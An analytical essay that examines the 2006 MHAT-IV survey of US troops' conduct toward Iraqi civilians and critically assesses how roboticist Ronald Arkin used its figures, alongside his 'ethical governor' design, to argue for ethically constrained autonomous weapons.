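# The 2006 MHAT-IV Soldier Survey in Ronald Arkin's Case for Ethical Robots

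## What the 2006 survey asked and what it found

Mental Health Advisory Team IV, or MHAT-IV, was a team of US Army specialists who surveyed 1,320 American soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. Most of its questions, like those of earlier teams, were about stress, morale and medical care. MHAT-IV was also the first of these teams to ask troops how they treated Iraqi civilians and whether they would report a comrade who abused one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later used the answers to argue for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

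Readers need a few legal terms to understand the questions. A noncombatant is someone who takes no part in the fighting and whom soldiers may not lawfully attack. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law, so a unit that bends them has disobeyed its commanders but has not necessarily committed a war crime.

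Conduct can also be lawful without being right. In *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training*, a thesis by a Marine major, Clark (2009) considers a hypothetical ambush in which insurgents fire on a squad from a village full of civilians. The law and the rules of engagement both permit the squad leader to shoot back, because the insurgents have made their position a lawful target, but Clark doubts that the squad leader should.

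### The team and its assignment

The Army's senior medical officer and its personnel staff chartered the first Mental Health Advisory Team in 2003, according to the cover of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Operation Iraqi Freedom (OIF) Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Report* (2003). That team surveyed 756 soldiers and investigated a rise in suicides in July 2003. Later teams followed about once a year. The fourth had the same basic job of assessing the troops' mental health, examining their care and recommending improvements. It reported its findings in the U.S. Army Surgeon General's 89-page *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

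Colonel Carl Castro, chief of military psychiatry at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, led the team, with the psychologist Major Dennis McGurk and the behavioral health specialist Matthew Baker.

*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's press release, names all three and says the new questions were added because leaders in Iraq wanted to improve training in battlefield ethics.

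General George Casey, then the commander of the multinational force in Iraq, asked for the ethics questions while the study was under way, Rear Admiral Richard Jeffries, the Marine Corps's medical officer, told reporters, according to *DOD survey shows ethical struggle in war* (2007). Recent scandals may also have been part of the reason for the questions, though Harben mentions only training. Photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison had become public in 2004. At Haditha in November 2005, a Marine patrol killed 24 Iraqis, including three women and six children, after a roadside bomb killed a Marine. The case drew wide attention in 2006.

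### Who answered, and how

Troops filled in anonymous questionnaires, and the team also held focus groups. All the percentages come from the questionnaires, so they are based on what troops said about their own acts and attitudes.

Officials said that the 2006 study covered the units with the most exposure to combat, HuffPost reported. The U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) describes the sampling method in more detail. It covers the following year's survey in Iraq, which used a "virtually identical" sampling design. In 2007 eight brigade combat teams, the Army's main fighting formations, each had to supply 25 soldiers from each of ten companies. Eight of the ten were line companies, which do the fighting, and two were support companies. Local medical staff and commanders picked the companies and the soldiers, largely according to who was available.

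The 2007 team warned that its results did not represent the roughly 138,000 Army soldiers then in Iraq, though it had no reason to think that anyone had slanted the selection. It said that only a random sample could show how common a behavior was among those soldiers. The same limits apply to the 2006 percentages, which describe mostly young, low-ranking soldiers in fighting units. According to *Where Are We?* (Ellis, 2013), a thesis at the Army's staff college, 57 percent of the respondents were junior enlisted soldiers and 37 percent were sergeants and other non-commissioned officers. Nearly half of the respondents were aged 20 to 24.

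Members of MHAT-IV wrote the ethics questions with other military experts. Respondents used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to answer five questions on attitudes and six on reporting. For five questions on conduct, they reported how often something had happened during the current deployment, from "never" to "five or more times". They answered five questions on training with a yes or no.

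Nobody had validated these questions. For post-traumatic stress, the team could use a checklist already tested on soldiers, so a given score had a known meaning. No such norm exists for the share of soldiers who curse at civilians, so readers cannot independently tell whether 28 percent is high or low for an army at war.

### The results

The table gives the percentage of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with a statement, reported an act at least once, or answered yes to a question on training. The soldiers' figures come from Ellis, who reproduced them from the MHAT-IV report. Most of the Marines' figures come from a list that Human Rights First, an advocacy group in New York, issued with its statement on the survey. The last column gives a different set of 2006 figures for soldiers, taken from *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller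 and colleagues, 2011), published in the medical journal The Lancet. A dash means that the source list has no such figure.

| Group | Item | Soldiers, from Ellis | Marines, from Human Rights First | Soldiers, from Warner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Insulted or cursed at noncombatants in their presence | 28% | – | 37% |
| | Damaged or destroyed property when it was not necessary | 9% | – | 13% |
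| | Hit or kicked a noncombatant when it was not necessary | – | – | 6% |
| | Members of my unit modify the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 8% | – | 11% |
| | Members of my unit ignore the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 5% | – | 6% |
| Attitudes | All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% | – |
| | All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% | – |
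| | Torture should be allowed if it will save the life of a soldier or Marine | 41% | 44% | – |
| | Torture should be allowed to gather important information about insurgents | 36% | 39% | – |
| | I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% | – |
| Would report a unit member for | Injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% | 44% |
| | Stealing from a noncombatant | 50% | – | 38% |
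| | Mistreating a noncombatant | 46% | – | 36% |
| | Violating the rules of engagement | 47% | – | 36% |
| | Not following general orders | 46% | – | 37% |
| | Unnecessarily destroying private property | 43% | – | 31% |
| Training | Training made clear how I should behave toward noncombatants | 86% | – | – |
| | Received training in the proper treatment of noncombatants | 82% | – | – |
| | That training was adequate | 78% | – | – |
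| | Met ethical situations in which I did not know how to respond | 28% | – | – |

Soldiers and Marines gave similar answers on torture and on risking their own safety. They differed more on dignity and respect, and most of all on reporting. Clark puts the average share of Marines who would report a violation at 34 percent across offenses, while the six percentages for soldiers average about 48 percent.

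### What the percentages count

"Agree" in these figures means "agree" or "strongly agree". The 53 percent of soldiers who did not agree that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect therefore include people who gave a neutral answer, perhaps a large number. Likewise, the figure of 25 percent for risking one's own safety does not mean that three in four soldiers would refuse to help. Neutral answers to such questions can be common. When Ellis asked 71 officers at the staff college a nearly identical question about torture to save a comrade's life, 14 percent agreed, 48 percent disagreed and 38 percent were neutral. Those officers were older and far more senior than the troops in Iraq, so their answers do not show how the 2006 answers were split.

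In the conduct figures, a soldier who cursed at a civilian once in eight months counts the same as one who did it every day. Two of the five conduct questions ask how members of the respondent's unit treated the rules of engagement, so several soldiers in one platoon could have had the same incident in mind, and their answers cannot be read as admissions of their own conduct.

The most widely quoted result was that about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines had "mistreated" noncombatants. HuffPost described this as 10 percent "personally abusing Iraqi civilians". Harben's release defines mistreatment as needlessly damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant. Since 9 percent of soldiers reported needless damage to property, property must account for most of the total. The total excludes insults, which more than a quarter of soldiers reported. Wood (2007),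 in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, adds stealing to the definition, but stealing appears only in the questions about reporting others, so Harben's version fits the questionnaire better.

None of the five conduct questions concerned killing, wounding or torture. The ethics questions mentioned killing only when asking whether respondents would report a comrade for it, and torture only when asking whether it "should be allowed". For the gravest breaches of the laws of war, the answers therefore show soldiers' opinions and intentions, but not how often soldiers committed them.

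### Anger, combat and mental health

Soldiers with high levels of anger, those who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem were each nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, according to Harben. A positive screen means that a soldier's answers passed a threshold for depression, anxiety or acute stress; it is not a diagnosis. Soldiers who screened positive were twice as likely as the rest to report hitting or kicking noncombatants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

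It is hard to say which of these factors caused the misconduct. Combat was also the main determinant of a soldier's mental health in the survey, so the soldiers who were angry, distressed or heavily exposed to combat were largely the same people. Opportunity also matters, because soldiers who leave the base more often both see more fighting and meet more civilians, as the U.S. Army Surgeon General's 2008 report pointed out. Warner and colleagues noted that the 2006 survey came without a systematic statistical analysis of what predicted misconduct, which their own later study set out to provide.

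### The release in May 2007

The MHAT-IV report is dated 17 November 2006, and commanders in Iraq and the heads of the services received it that month. In April 2007 General James Conway, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, ordered an inquiry into the Corps's ethics training. The public learned of the results on 4 May 2007, when the Pentagon held a press briefing and the Army posted a redacted copy of the report.

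Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army Surgeon General, told reporters that troops who see their friends killed and injured will naturally feel anger, and that good leadership kept them from acting on it. Wood quotes her saying, "They're not torturing the people." The survey could not establish that, because its conduct questions did not cover torture. Her broader assurance that troops had not acted on their thoughts is also hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who admitted mistreatment.

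Maureen Byrnes, the director of Human Rights First, blamed the torture answers on senior civilian officials, who in her view had confused the troops by refusing to say plainly what counted as torture. Within a week, General David Petraeus, by then the commander in Iraq, wrote an open letter to his forces. It said that some might argue that torture would make them more effective, but "They would be wrong," as RFE/RL (2007) reported.

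### Two sets of figures for the same soldiers

Warner and colleagues give their 2006 figures as counts out of 1,320 soldiers, the same number as in the Army's release. But all ten figures that appear in both sources differ, and those from Warner and colleagues are always less favorable. They count 173 soldiers who damaged property needlessly, while the Army's 9 percent would be about 119. They count 581 who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while the Army's 55 percent would be about 726.

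Skipped questions alone cannot explain the differences between the Army's published figures and those of Warner and colleagues. Leaving out people who gave no answer raises every percentage, but the Army's figures are higher for reporting and lower for misconduct.

The Surgeon General's 2008 report gives a third set of figures for 2006: 34.6 percent for insults, 10.9 percent for property damage and 5.3 percent for hitting or kicking. These differ because the 2007 team adjusted the numbers to describe a standard soldier (male, junior enlisted and nine months into his deployment) so that it could compare the two years fairly. It also used data from 1,368 soldiers for 2006 instead of 1,320. The gap between the Army's original figures and Warner and colleagues' counts remains unexplained.

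On most points, the Army's figures and those of Warner and colleagues differ only in degree. In both, a small minority admitted causing needless damage, and a much larger share did not commit to reporting a comrade. The exception is the most serious item, injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. According to the Army, most soldiers would report a comrade for this, while Warner and colleagues found that fewer than half said they would.

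## How Arkin argues from the survey to robots

Ronald Arkin directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His project on the ethics of armed robots, for the US Army Research Office, began on 1 July 2006, eight weeks before the MHAT-IV survey in Iraq. The survey therefore cannot have prompted the project, though Arkin later used it as evidence.

Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists two aims. One was to find out what the military, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought of robots that kill. His laboratory ran an online opinion survey for this, separate from MHAT-IV, and 66 percent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. Arkin's own test is whether a robot obeys the laws of war better than soldiers actually do, so a robot could pass it and still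 sometimes break the law.

The other aim was to build the laws of war and the rules of engagement into a robot's control software. That work led to a technical report in 2007 and the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in May 2009. Its publisher, Routledge, calls the goal an "artificial conscience". Arkin's 2010 journal article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, draws on the book and lists twelve findings from MHAT-IV.

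### The twelve findings

The table groups Arkin's findings by what they measure.

| What it measures | Findings in Arkin's list |
|---|---|
| Conduct | About 10% mistreated noncombatants; just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement |
| Attitudes | 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect; well over a third would allow torture; 17% would treat all noncombatants as insurgents |
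| Reporting | If a comrade injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not commit to reporting him; 43% and 30% would report needless damage to property; fewer than half would report unethical behavior |
| Guidance | Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear not to mistreat noncombatants; 28% and 31% had met ethical situations they did not know how to handle, despite training |
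| Circumstances | Angry troops were twice as likely to behave unethically; combat experience, especially losing a team member, went with more violations |

Arkin's percentages match the Army's published figures. Only two of the twelve findings measure how common any misconduct was, and one of those concerns the respondent's unit. On whether soldiers would report the most serious misconduct, Arkin gives the 45 percent who did not agree, a group that includes neutral answers, but does not state that a majority did agree. He omits the 86 percent of soldiers who said their training had made clear how to behave toward noncombatants. But he also omits insults, the most common misconduct, which would have helped his case.

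Arkin then remarks that the survey is "by no means the first report of battlefield atrocities". In an endnote he defines an atrocity as the killing of a noncombatant, including an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded. MHAT-IV reported no atrocities by that definition, because its questions about conduct did not cover killing.

### The argument step by step

Arkin does not number his premises, but the argument runs as follows:

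1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous weapons in them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. The causes lie in human nature, so they persist even among trained troops.
4. Engineers can build machines that lack those causes.
5. Machines can therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

The survey has no bearing on premise 1. Arkin calls the two halves of that premise his assumptions in a statement for the radio program The World, written shortly before the book came out. These assumptions matter because someone who accepts them has to ask how to restrain such weapons, while someone who rejects them can still ask whether anyone should build the weapons.

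Arkin uses the survey mainly to support premise 2. He told The World that the Surgeon General's report had documented soldiers' "tendency towards ethical infractions" well. His claim is fair for minor abuse, since about a tenth of the respondents admitted to it.

He also uses the survey to support premise 3, but his wording varies a good deal. In the 2010 article he concludes that it is unrealistic to expect "normal human beings by their very nature" to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, "even when trained". In a 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says only that strict obedience seems out of reach for "a significant number of soldiers", citing MHAT-IV alone. The survey supports the 2013 version much better. If one soldier in ten admits to mistreating civilians, that may well be a significant number, but it does not show that normal people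 are incapable of obedience.

Arkin's list of likely causes of war crimes also fits poorly with an appeal to human nature. It includes revenge, frustration and pleasure in killing, along with poor training, unclear orders, high turnover among commanders and pressure to produce a high body count. Armies cause the last four themselves and might correct them.

Premise 4 is a claim about engineering, so a survey of soldiers cannot support it. Arkin relies instead on his six reasons and a prototype. In the 2013 essay, he argues that if the conclusion holds, there may even be a moral duty to use such robots. He compares this with the position of Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that had called the use of precision-guided weapons in cities a moral imperative.

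### Six reasons why robots could do better

In the 2010 article, Arkin gives the reasons before he presents the survey, and he does not match them to the survey's findings. The table pairs each reason with the closest MHAT-IV result.

| Arkin's reason | Closest survey result | In his list of twelve? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target | 25% of soldiers and 24% of Marines would risk their own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | No |
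| Robots will have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls | None | – |
| Robots need have no anger, fear or frustration | Angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants | Yes |
| Robots need not distort new information to fit what they expect | None | – |
| Robots can combine more information, faster, before firing | None | – |
| Robots can watch everyone on the battlefield and report violations | Many troops would not commit to reporting a comrade, even for killing an innocent noncombatant | Yes |

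The survey matches Arkin's argument best on anger, because it links anger to what soldiers said they had done. But Arkin does want robots to have some counterpart to emotion. His laboratory programmed a model of guilt, meant to make a robot change its behavior after doing something wrong.

The survey matches Arkin's argument less closely on self-protection. Arkin writes in the 2013 essay that robots can take on risk for the sake of noncombatants, which soldiers learn to do but some find hard in practice. The survey's personal-risk question would have been the obvious evidence for this, but it concerns running to help a civilian in danger, which is different from holding fire when someone approaching might be an attacker. MHAT-IV had no question about holding fire in that situation.

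Soldiers' reluctance to report each other suggests a use for an impartial observer. But an unarmed robot could do that job, so the reporting figures are not a reason to let a robot fire weapons.

The three reasons without a match in the survey all concern honest mistakes. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes this partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their picture of events. MHAT-IV had no question on mistaken identity, so it doesn't support these three reasons, which are half of Arkin's total.

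### How the ethical governor works

The ethical governor is the part of Arkin's design that decides whether a robot may fire. He named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. A human must first have authorized lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a separate prototype that advises the operator about that responsibility before the mission. The governor then handles each proposed attack in this order:

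1. **Proposal.** The robot's controller proposes to attack a target.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The robot's perception software labels each target as, say, a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
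3. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks the statements against a list of forbidden attacks. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement can differ from mission to mission. If a single prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and tells the planning software which one it was.
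4. **Obligations.** It is not enough that nothing forbids the attack. At least one standing order must require it, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Otherwise the robot holds its fire.
5. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for a way to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 it accepts no collateral damage, and at level 5 it accepts a high level.
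6. **Decision.** The governor either lets the attack go ahead with the chosen weapon and release point, or suppresses it, and the robot carries on with its mission.

The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation does, and D ≤ L(m), where D is the lowest expected collateral damage that the search can find and L(m) is the limit for a target of military importance m.

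### The tests

Arkin and his colleagues tried the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software. In one scenario, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an order to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor next checks whether the attack would be proportionate.

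The drone carries missiles and 500-pound bombs. In the simulation a bomb has a 90 percent chance of stopping a small convoy and a missile only 20 percent, so the governor starts with the bomb. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital, because the law forbids them, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so many deaths. It then finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack. The people in the taxi may die, but Arkin's design counts the attack as a success because the laws of war allow some unintended civilian deaths and the governor has kept the expected number low.

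In the other scenario, enemy fighters have gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. The scenario has a real precedent, which Arkin cites in the slides for a 2014 talk, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*. A September 2006 news story reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so human beings had shown the restraint that Arkin wanted from the machine.

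Another of Arkin's examples is a recording from an American attack helicopter. The pilot reports that a man is wounded, and a second voice, which Arkin believes to be a commander's, orders the pilot to hit him. The governor's rules would forbid this, because they treat a wounded enemy who is out of the fight as a noncombatant. But the robot would have to recognize that the man was wounded, and Arkin lists this in his slides as an unsolved research problem.

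The MissionLab tests took place entirely in software, and the researchers made up the figures for blast radius and acceptable damage. They also set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. Above all, they assumed that the drone could identify its targets correctly. If the convoy had been full of refugees and the perception software had labeled it as the enemy, the governor would have approved the same attack. The tests show that the software can apply coded rules to correctly labeled targets, but they did not measure whether it would make fewer errors than soldiers. In 2014, Arkin still listed fully automatic recognition of noncombatants in battle as an open problem.

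### Older evidence about soldiers

MHAT-IV is the most systematic evidence in the 2010 article, but Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans, which he knew through the historian Joanna Bourke. In that study, all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Arkin calls the numbers "staggering". Unlike MHAT-IV, the study covered killing, but it counted witnesses and killers together, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the men had taken part. A single massacre witnessed by a whole company would produce a very high percentage.

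He also cites S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian who wrote in 1947 that only about 15 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall gathered such figures systematically, which Arkin does not mention. Even if the figures are right, they give little support to premise 2, because men who do not shoot may be poor fighters but are not killing civilians. Arkin uses the figures to show how hard it is to turn people into effective soldiers, which is a military rather than a humanitarian argument for robots.

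### How Arkin limited his claim

In his statement for The World, Arkin said that robots should work alongside troops on special tasks, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, and that he had in mind "the so-called war after next". He also wanted to keep robots away from places with many civilians, and he never proposed replacing armies with them.

Arkin later tightened these limits. In the 2013 essay he wrote that robots could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and called his own work "baby-steps". He limited their use to wars between states and ruled out the conflicts of the time, which were typically counterinsurgencies. His 2014 slides repeat that restriction and all twelve survey findings.

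This is a problem for his use of MHAT-IV. The soldiers surveyed were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, the kind of war that Arkin excludes from his proposal for robots. His narrower claim compares robots with soldiers in wars between states, fought away from towns, and the survey is much weaker evidence of how soldiers behave there.

In 2013, Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until the technology met international standards. Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for a moratorium that April. Arkin thought a permanent ban was premature because researchers did not yet know whether robots could better protect noncombatants, but he said he would not oppose a ban if international society chose one. In 2019, he and six others wrote a proposal for regulating autonomous weapons. The group included Stuart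 Russell and Toby Walsh, two computer scientists who had campaigned for a ban.

Arkin also leaves the survey out of some of his later writing. His 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, repeats all six reasons, five of them almost unchanged, but does not mention MHAT-IV in its text. He judged in the chapter that battlefield use of ethical autonomy was "likely a decade or two away".

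In 2025 Arkin returned to the convoy, the hospital and the taxi in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Alan Wagner and two engineers from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They propose a score for each weapon in a given use. Zero means the use would be illegal, 1 means the weapon meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. The score does not take soldiers' actual conduct into account.

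## What the survey shows about soldiers

Arkin's boldest claim about soldiers is that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, "even when trained". Taken literally, this implies that most soldiers in heavy fighting break the rules and that training makes little difference. The MHAT-IV answers, and later answers to the same questions, allow a rough test of both implications.

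### The same figures turned around

*Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, lists the same twelve findings as Arkin, then restates four of them to show how many troops gave the better answer. The author argues that Arkin and others underestimate soldiers, most of whom behaved well in one of the deadliest campaigns for American ground troops in decades.

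| Topic | Duck of Minerva's version | What the Army's figures support |
|---|---|---|
| Mistreatment | About 90% respected noncombatants by not needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking anyone | About 90% did not report such acts, but 28% of soldiers reported insults or cursing |
| Dignity and respect | 53% of soldiers and Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve it | 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed; 53% is the share of soldiers who did not |
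| Torture | Well over 60% said it should never be allowed | 59% of soldiers and 56% of Marines did not agree to it to save a comrade's life; 64% and 61% did not agree to it to gather information |
| Treating all noncombatants as insurgents | 83% disagreed or strongly disagreed | 83% did not agree, a group that includes neutral answers |

The figure for dignity and respect is a mistake that turns a minority into a majority. The figures for torture and for treating noncombatants as insurgents count everyone who did not agree as disagreeing. The author also dates the survey to 2005, after the "surge" of extra American troops, but the team did its fieldwork in 2006 and the surge came in 2007. A bracketed note in the post adds that military necessity can excuse the use of force, but the questions covered only damage and blows that were "not necessary".

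The point about conduct still holds. Fewer than half of the soldiers reported any given act on the questionnaire. Even in the less favorable count by Warner and colleagues, only 37 percent reported the most common one, insulting or cursing at noncombatants. If most soldiers can get through months of combat without needlessly wrecking a home or hitting a civilian, that much restraint is not beyond normal human nature.

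Arkin's narrower claim about "a significant number" of soldiers still holds. Warner and colleagues studied an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, and 13.6 percent of a random sample admitted damaging property needlessly in the first few months of their deployment. If the sample was typical, that is about 475 soldiers in the brigade.

Duck of Minerva also asks how a survey can count what soldiers chose not to do. MHAT-IV's conduct questions did not cover restraint, but the survey of that brigade included a question about stopping mistreatment of noncombatants. Of 397 soldiers, 34 had seen a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so.

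### Opinions and acts

Most of the alarming MHAT-IV figures concern opinions, which are a poor guide to conduct. In the U.S. Army Surgeon General's 2008 report on the 2007 survey, analysts noted that social psychologists had found only a weak direct link between attitudes and behavior, and therefore concentrated on what soldiers said they had done.

Acting Surgeon General Pollock relied on the same distinction when she said that troops had not acted on such thoughts. Her assurance left out the tenth of troops who had reported mistreating noncombatants, though according to Wood she gave that figure at the same briefing.

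Pollock was right about most troops, though. In the Army's figures, 41 percent of soldiers would allow torture to save a comrade's life, while about 10 percent reported mistreatment. Even if everyone who reported mistreatment would also allow torture, about three-quarters of the soldiers who would allow it had not reported mistreating anyone. Pollock also called the ethics results the study's "most critical" findings, according to the Sun Journal.

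The answers about reporting a comrade are statements of intention, and a soldier who would not report abuse does not necessarily tolerate it. Carl Castro and Dennis McGurk, who had worked on MHAT-IV, later wrote that troops preferred to deal with unethical behavior within the team (quoted in Thompson and Jetly, *Battlefield ethics training*, 2014). A sergeant who pulls a soldier off a civilian and tells nobody would count as unwilling to report. Handling it this way may protect the civilian, but it keeps commanders from learning what happened. Arkin's figures on reporting are therefore better evidence that abuse stays hidden than that it is common.

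### What soldiers might hide or exaggerate

The MHAT-IV team surveyed American troops and the people who cared for them, but not Iraqis, so nobody can check the answers against what the civilians experienced. The answers could overstate or understate what happened.

Soldiers had a reason to hide misconduct, since they could face punishment if someone traced an answer back to them. The surveys were anonymous, which probably helped. Still, a fairly large share of the 2007 respondents did not give complete details of their unit, perhaps because they worried about being identified. Others may have given the answers they thought their leaders wanted.

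The words "when it was not necessary" could also hide misconduct. A soldier who smashed a family's furniture during a search and thought it justified could truthfully answer "never". Warner and colleagues explain that the questions were deliberately somewhat subjective, to encourage honesty.

Some soldiers may also have exaggerated their misconduct by boasting, filling in the form carelessly, or judging themselves more harshly than a military lawyer would. Opinions are especially easy to exaggerate. A soldier who has just lost a friend can tick "strongly agree" with a statement supporting torture out of anger, without intending to torture anyone.

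Underreporting of physical mistreatment seems a bigger risk than overreporting, because a soldier had little to gain by confessing to something that had not happened. Ninety percent of soldiers reported no mistreatment, which probably overstates the share who committed none. The surveys provide no way to measure the error.

### The 2007 survey

In autumn 2007, the Army asked soldiers in Iraq the same questions and analyzed 2,195 questionnaires. The adjusted figures for the two years show little change in conduct. The share of soldiers who reported hitting or kicking someone rose from 5.3 to 6.1 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share who reported needlessly damaging property rose from 10.9 to 13.6 percent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The only significant improvement was a drop from 10.0 to 7.4 percent in the share who said their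 unit modified the rules of engagement. The share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant fell from 45.5 to 41.2 percent.

These results seem at first to favor Arkin. About 80 percent of soldiers in both years had been trained in the proper treatment of noncombatants, and slightly more called the training adequate in 2007. Soldiers had also seen less combat in 2007, with the adjusted share who had been through an attack or ambush falling from 66 to 52 percent, yet mistreatment did not fall.

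But the Army had not yet tried much that was new. Although MHAT-IV had led to a recommendation for a battlefield-ethics program, Warner and colleagues report that no systematic program existed by mid-2007. The unchanged results are evidence against the training soldiers were already getting, but they cannot show that better training would fail.

Soldiers in the 2007 focus groups also doubted the value of classroom ethics training. One said that a 30-minute class would not change his opinion. Another wanted language lessons instead. He had nearly shot a man at a checkpoint while shouting a word that he thought meant "stop", and later learned that it meant "slow down".

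### A test of better training

The commander of Multi-National Division–Center, one of the American-led commands in Iraq, ordered a new training program in response to the 2007 results. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups of soldiers who served together watched clips from war films and discussed them, with their leader following a script. A scene from *Platoon* showed soldiers searching a village just after a fight, and one from *Black Hawk Down* raised the problem of telling whether a child is a combatant.

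Warner and colleagues assessed the program in one brigade on a 15-month deployment. Their "before" figures came from the 397 soldiers in that brigade who had answered the 2007 survey, three to four months into the deployment. The training took place between 11 December 2007 and 30 January 2008. Three to four months later, the researchers invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers from the brigade to answer the questions, and 421 agreed.

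The table shows the main results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Answer | Before training | After training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | 0.004 |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% | below 0.0001 |
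| Needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.093 |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | 0.0007 |
| Unit modified the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | 0.261 |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | below 0.0001 |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | below 0.0001 |
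| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | 0.0006 |
| Met ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% | below 0.0001 |

These are large changes for such a short session. The fall in hitting or kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, was not statistically significant, so the evidence that training reduced physical violence is weaker than the evidence on property and attitudes.

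The study also had no control group. Warner and colleagues could not assign some units to training and others to none, so anything else that changed in those months could have affected the answers. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individual soldiers. Thompson and Jetly wrongly describe the study as a comparison of the same soldiers before and after training.

The first survey covered soldiers' conduct since they arrived, and the second covered their conduct over the most recent three months. These periods were similar in length but came at different stages of the deployment, so conditions may have differed. About half of each group said they had been through an attack or ambush. If that question covered the whole deployment both times, the later group had seen little more combat after at least ten months than the earlier group had after three or four. The fighting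 may well have eased, which alone would have given soldiers fewer occasions for misconduct.

Warner and colleagues reply that misconduct normally increases with time in Iraq, so the training had to counteract that increase. The 2007 data support them only in part, because reported misconduct rose for the first nine or ten months of a deployment and then declined. The questions covered the whole deployment, so a soldier who had hit a civilian early on would still count as having done so later. The decline must therefore come from differences between the soldiers at each stage, or from what they remembered and were willing to admit.

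The training may also have taught soldiers which answers to give. Leaders presented the earlier survey results in the session, including soldiers' low willingness to report comrades. Warner and colleagues think it unlikely that this biased the answers, because the surveys were equally anonymous and the second came months after the training. Those points are reasonable, but a soldier could easily remember for three months that his commander wanted abuse reported.

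Despite these weaknesses, the study is some evidence that training makes a difference. Arkin could answer that the difference was too small. Although 97 percent of soldiers said the program had made clear how to behave, 36 percent still did not agree afterward that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. One in five had insulted or cursed at civilians in the previous three months, and one in twenty had needlessly damaged property.

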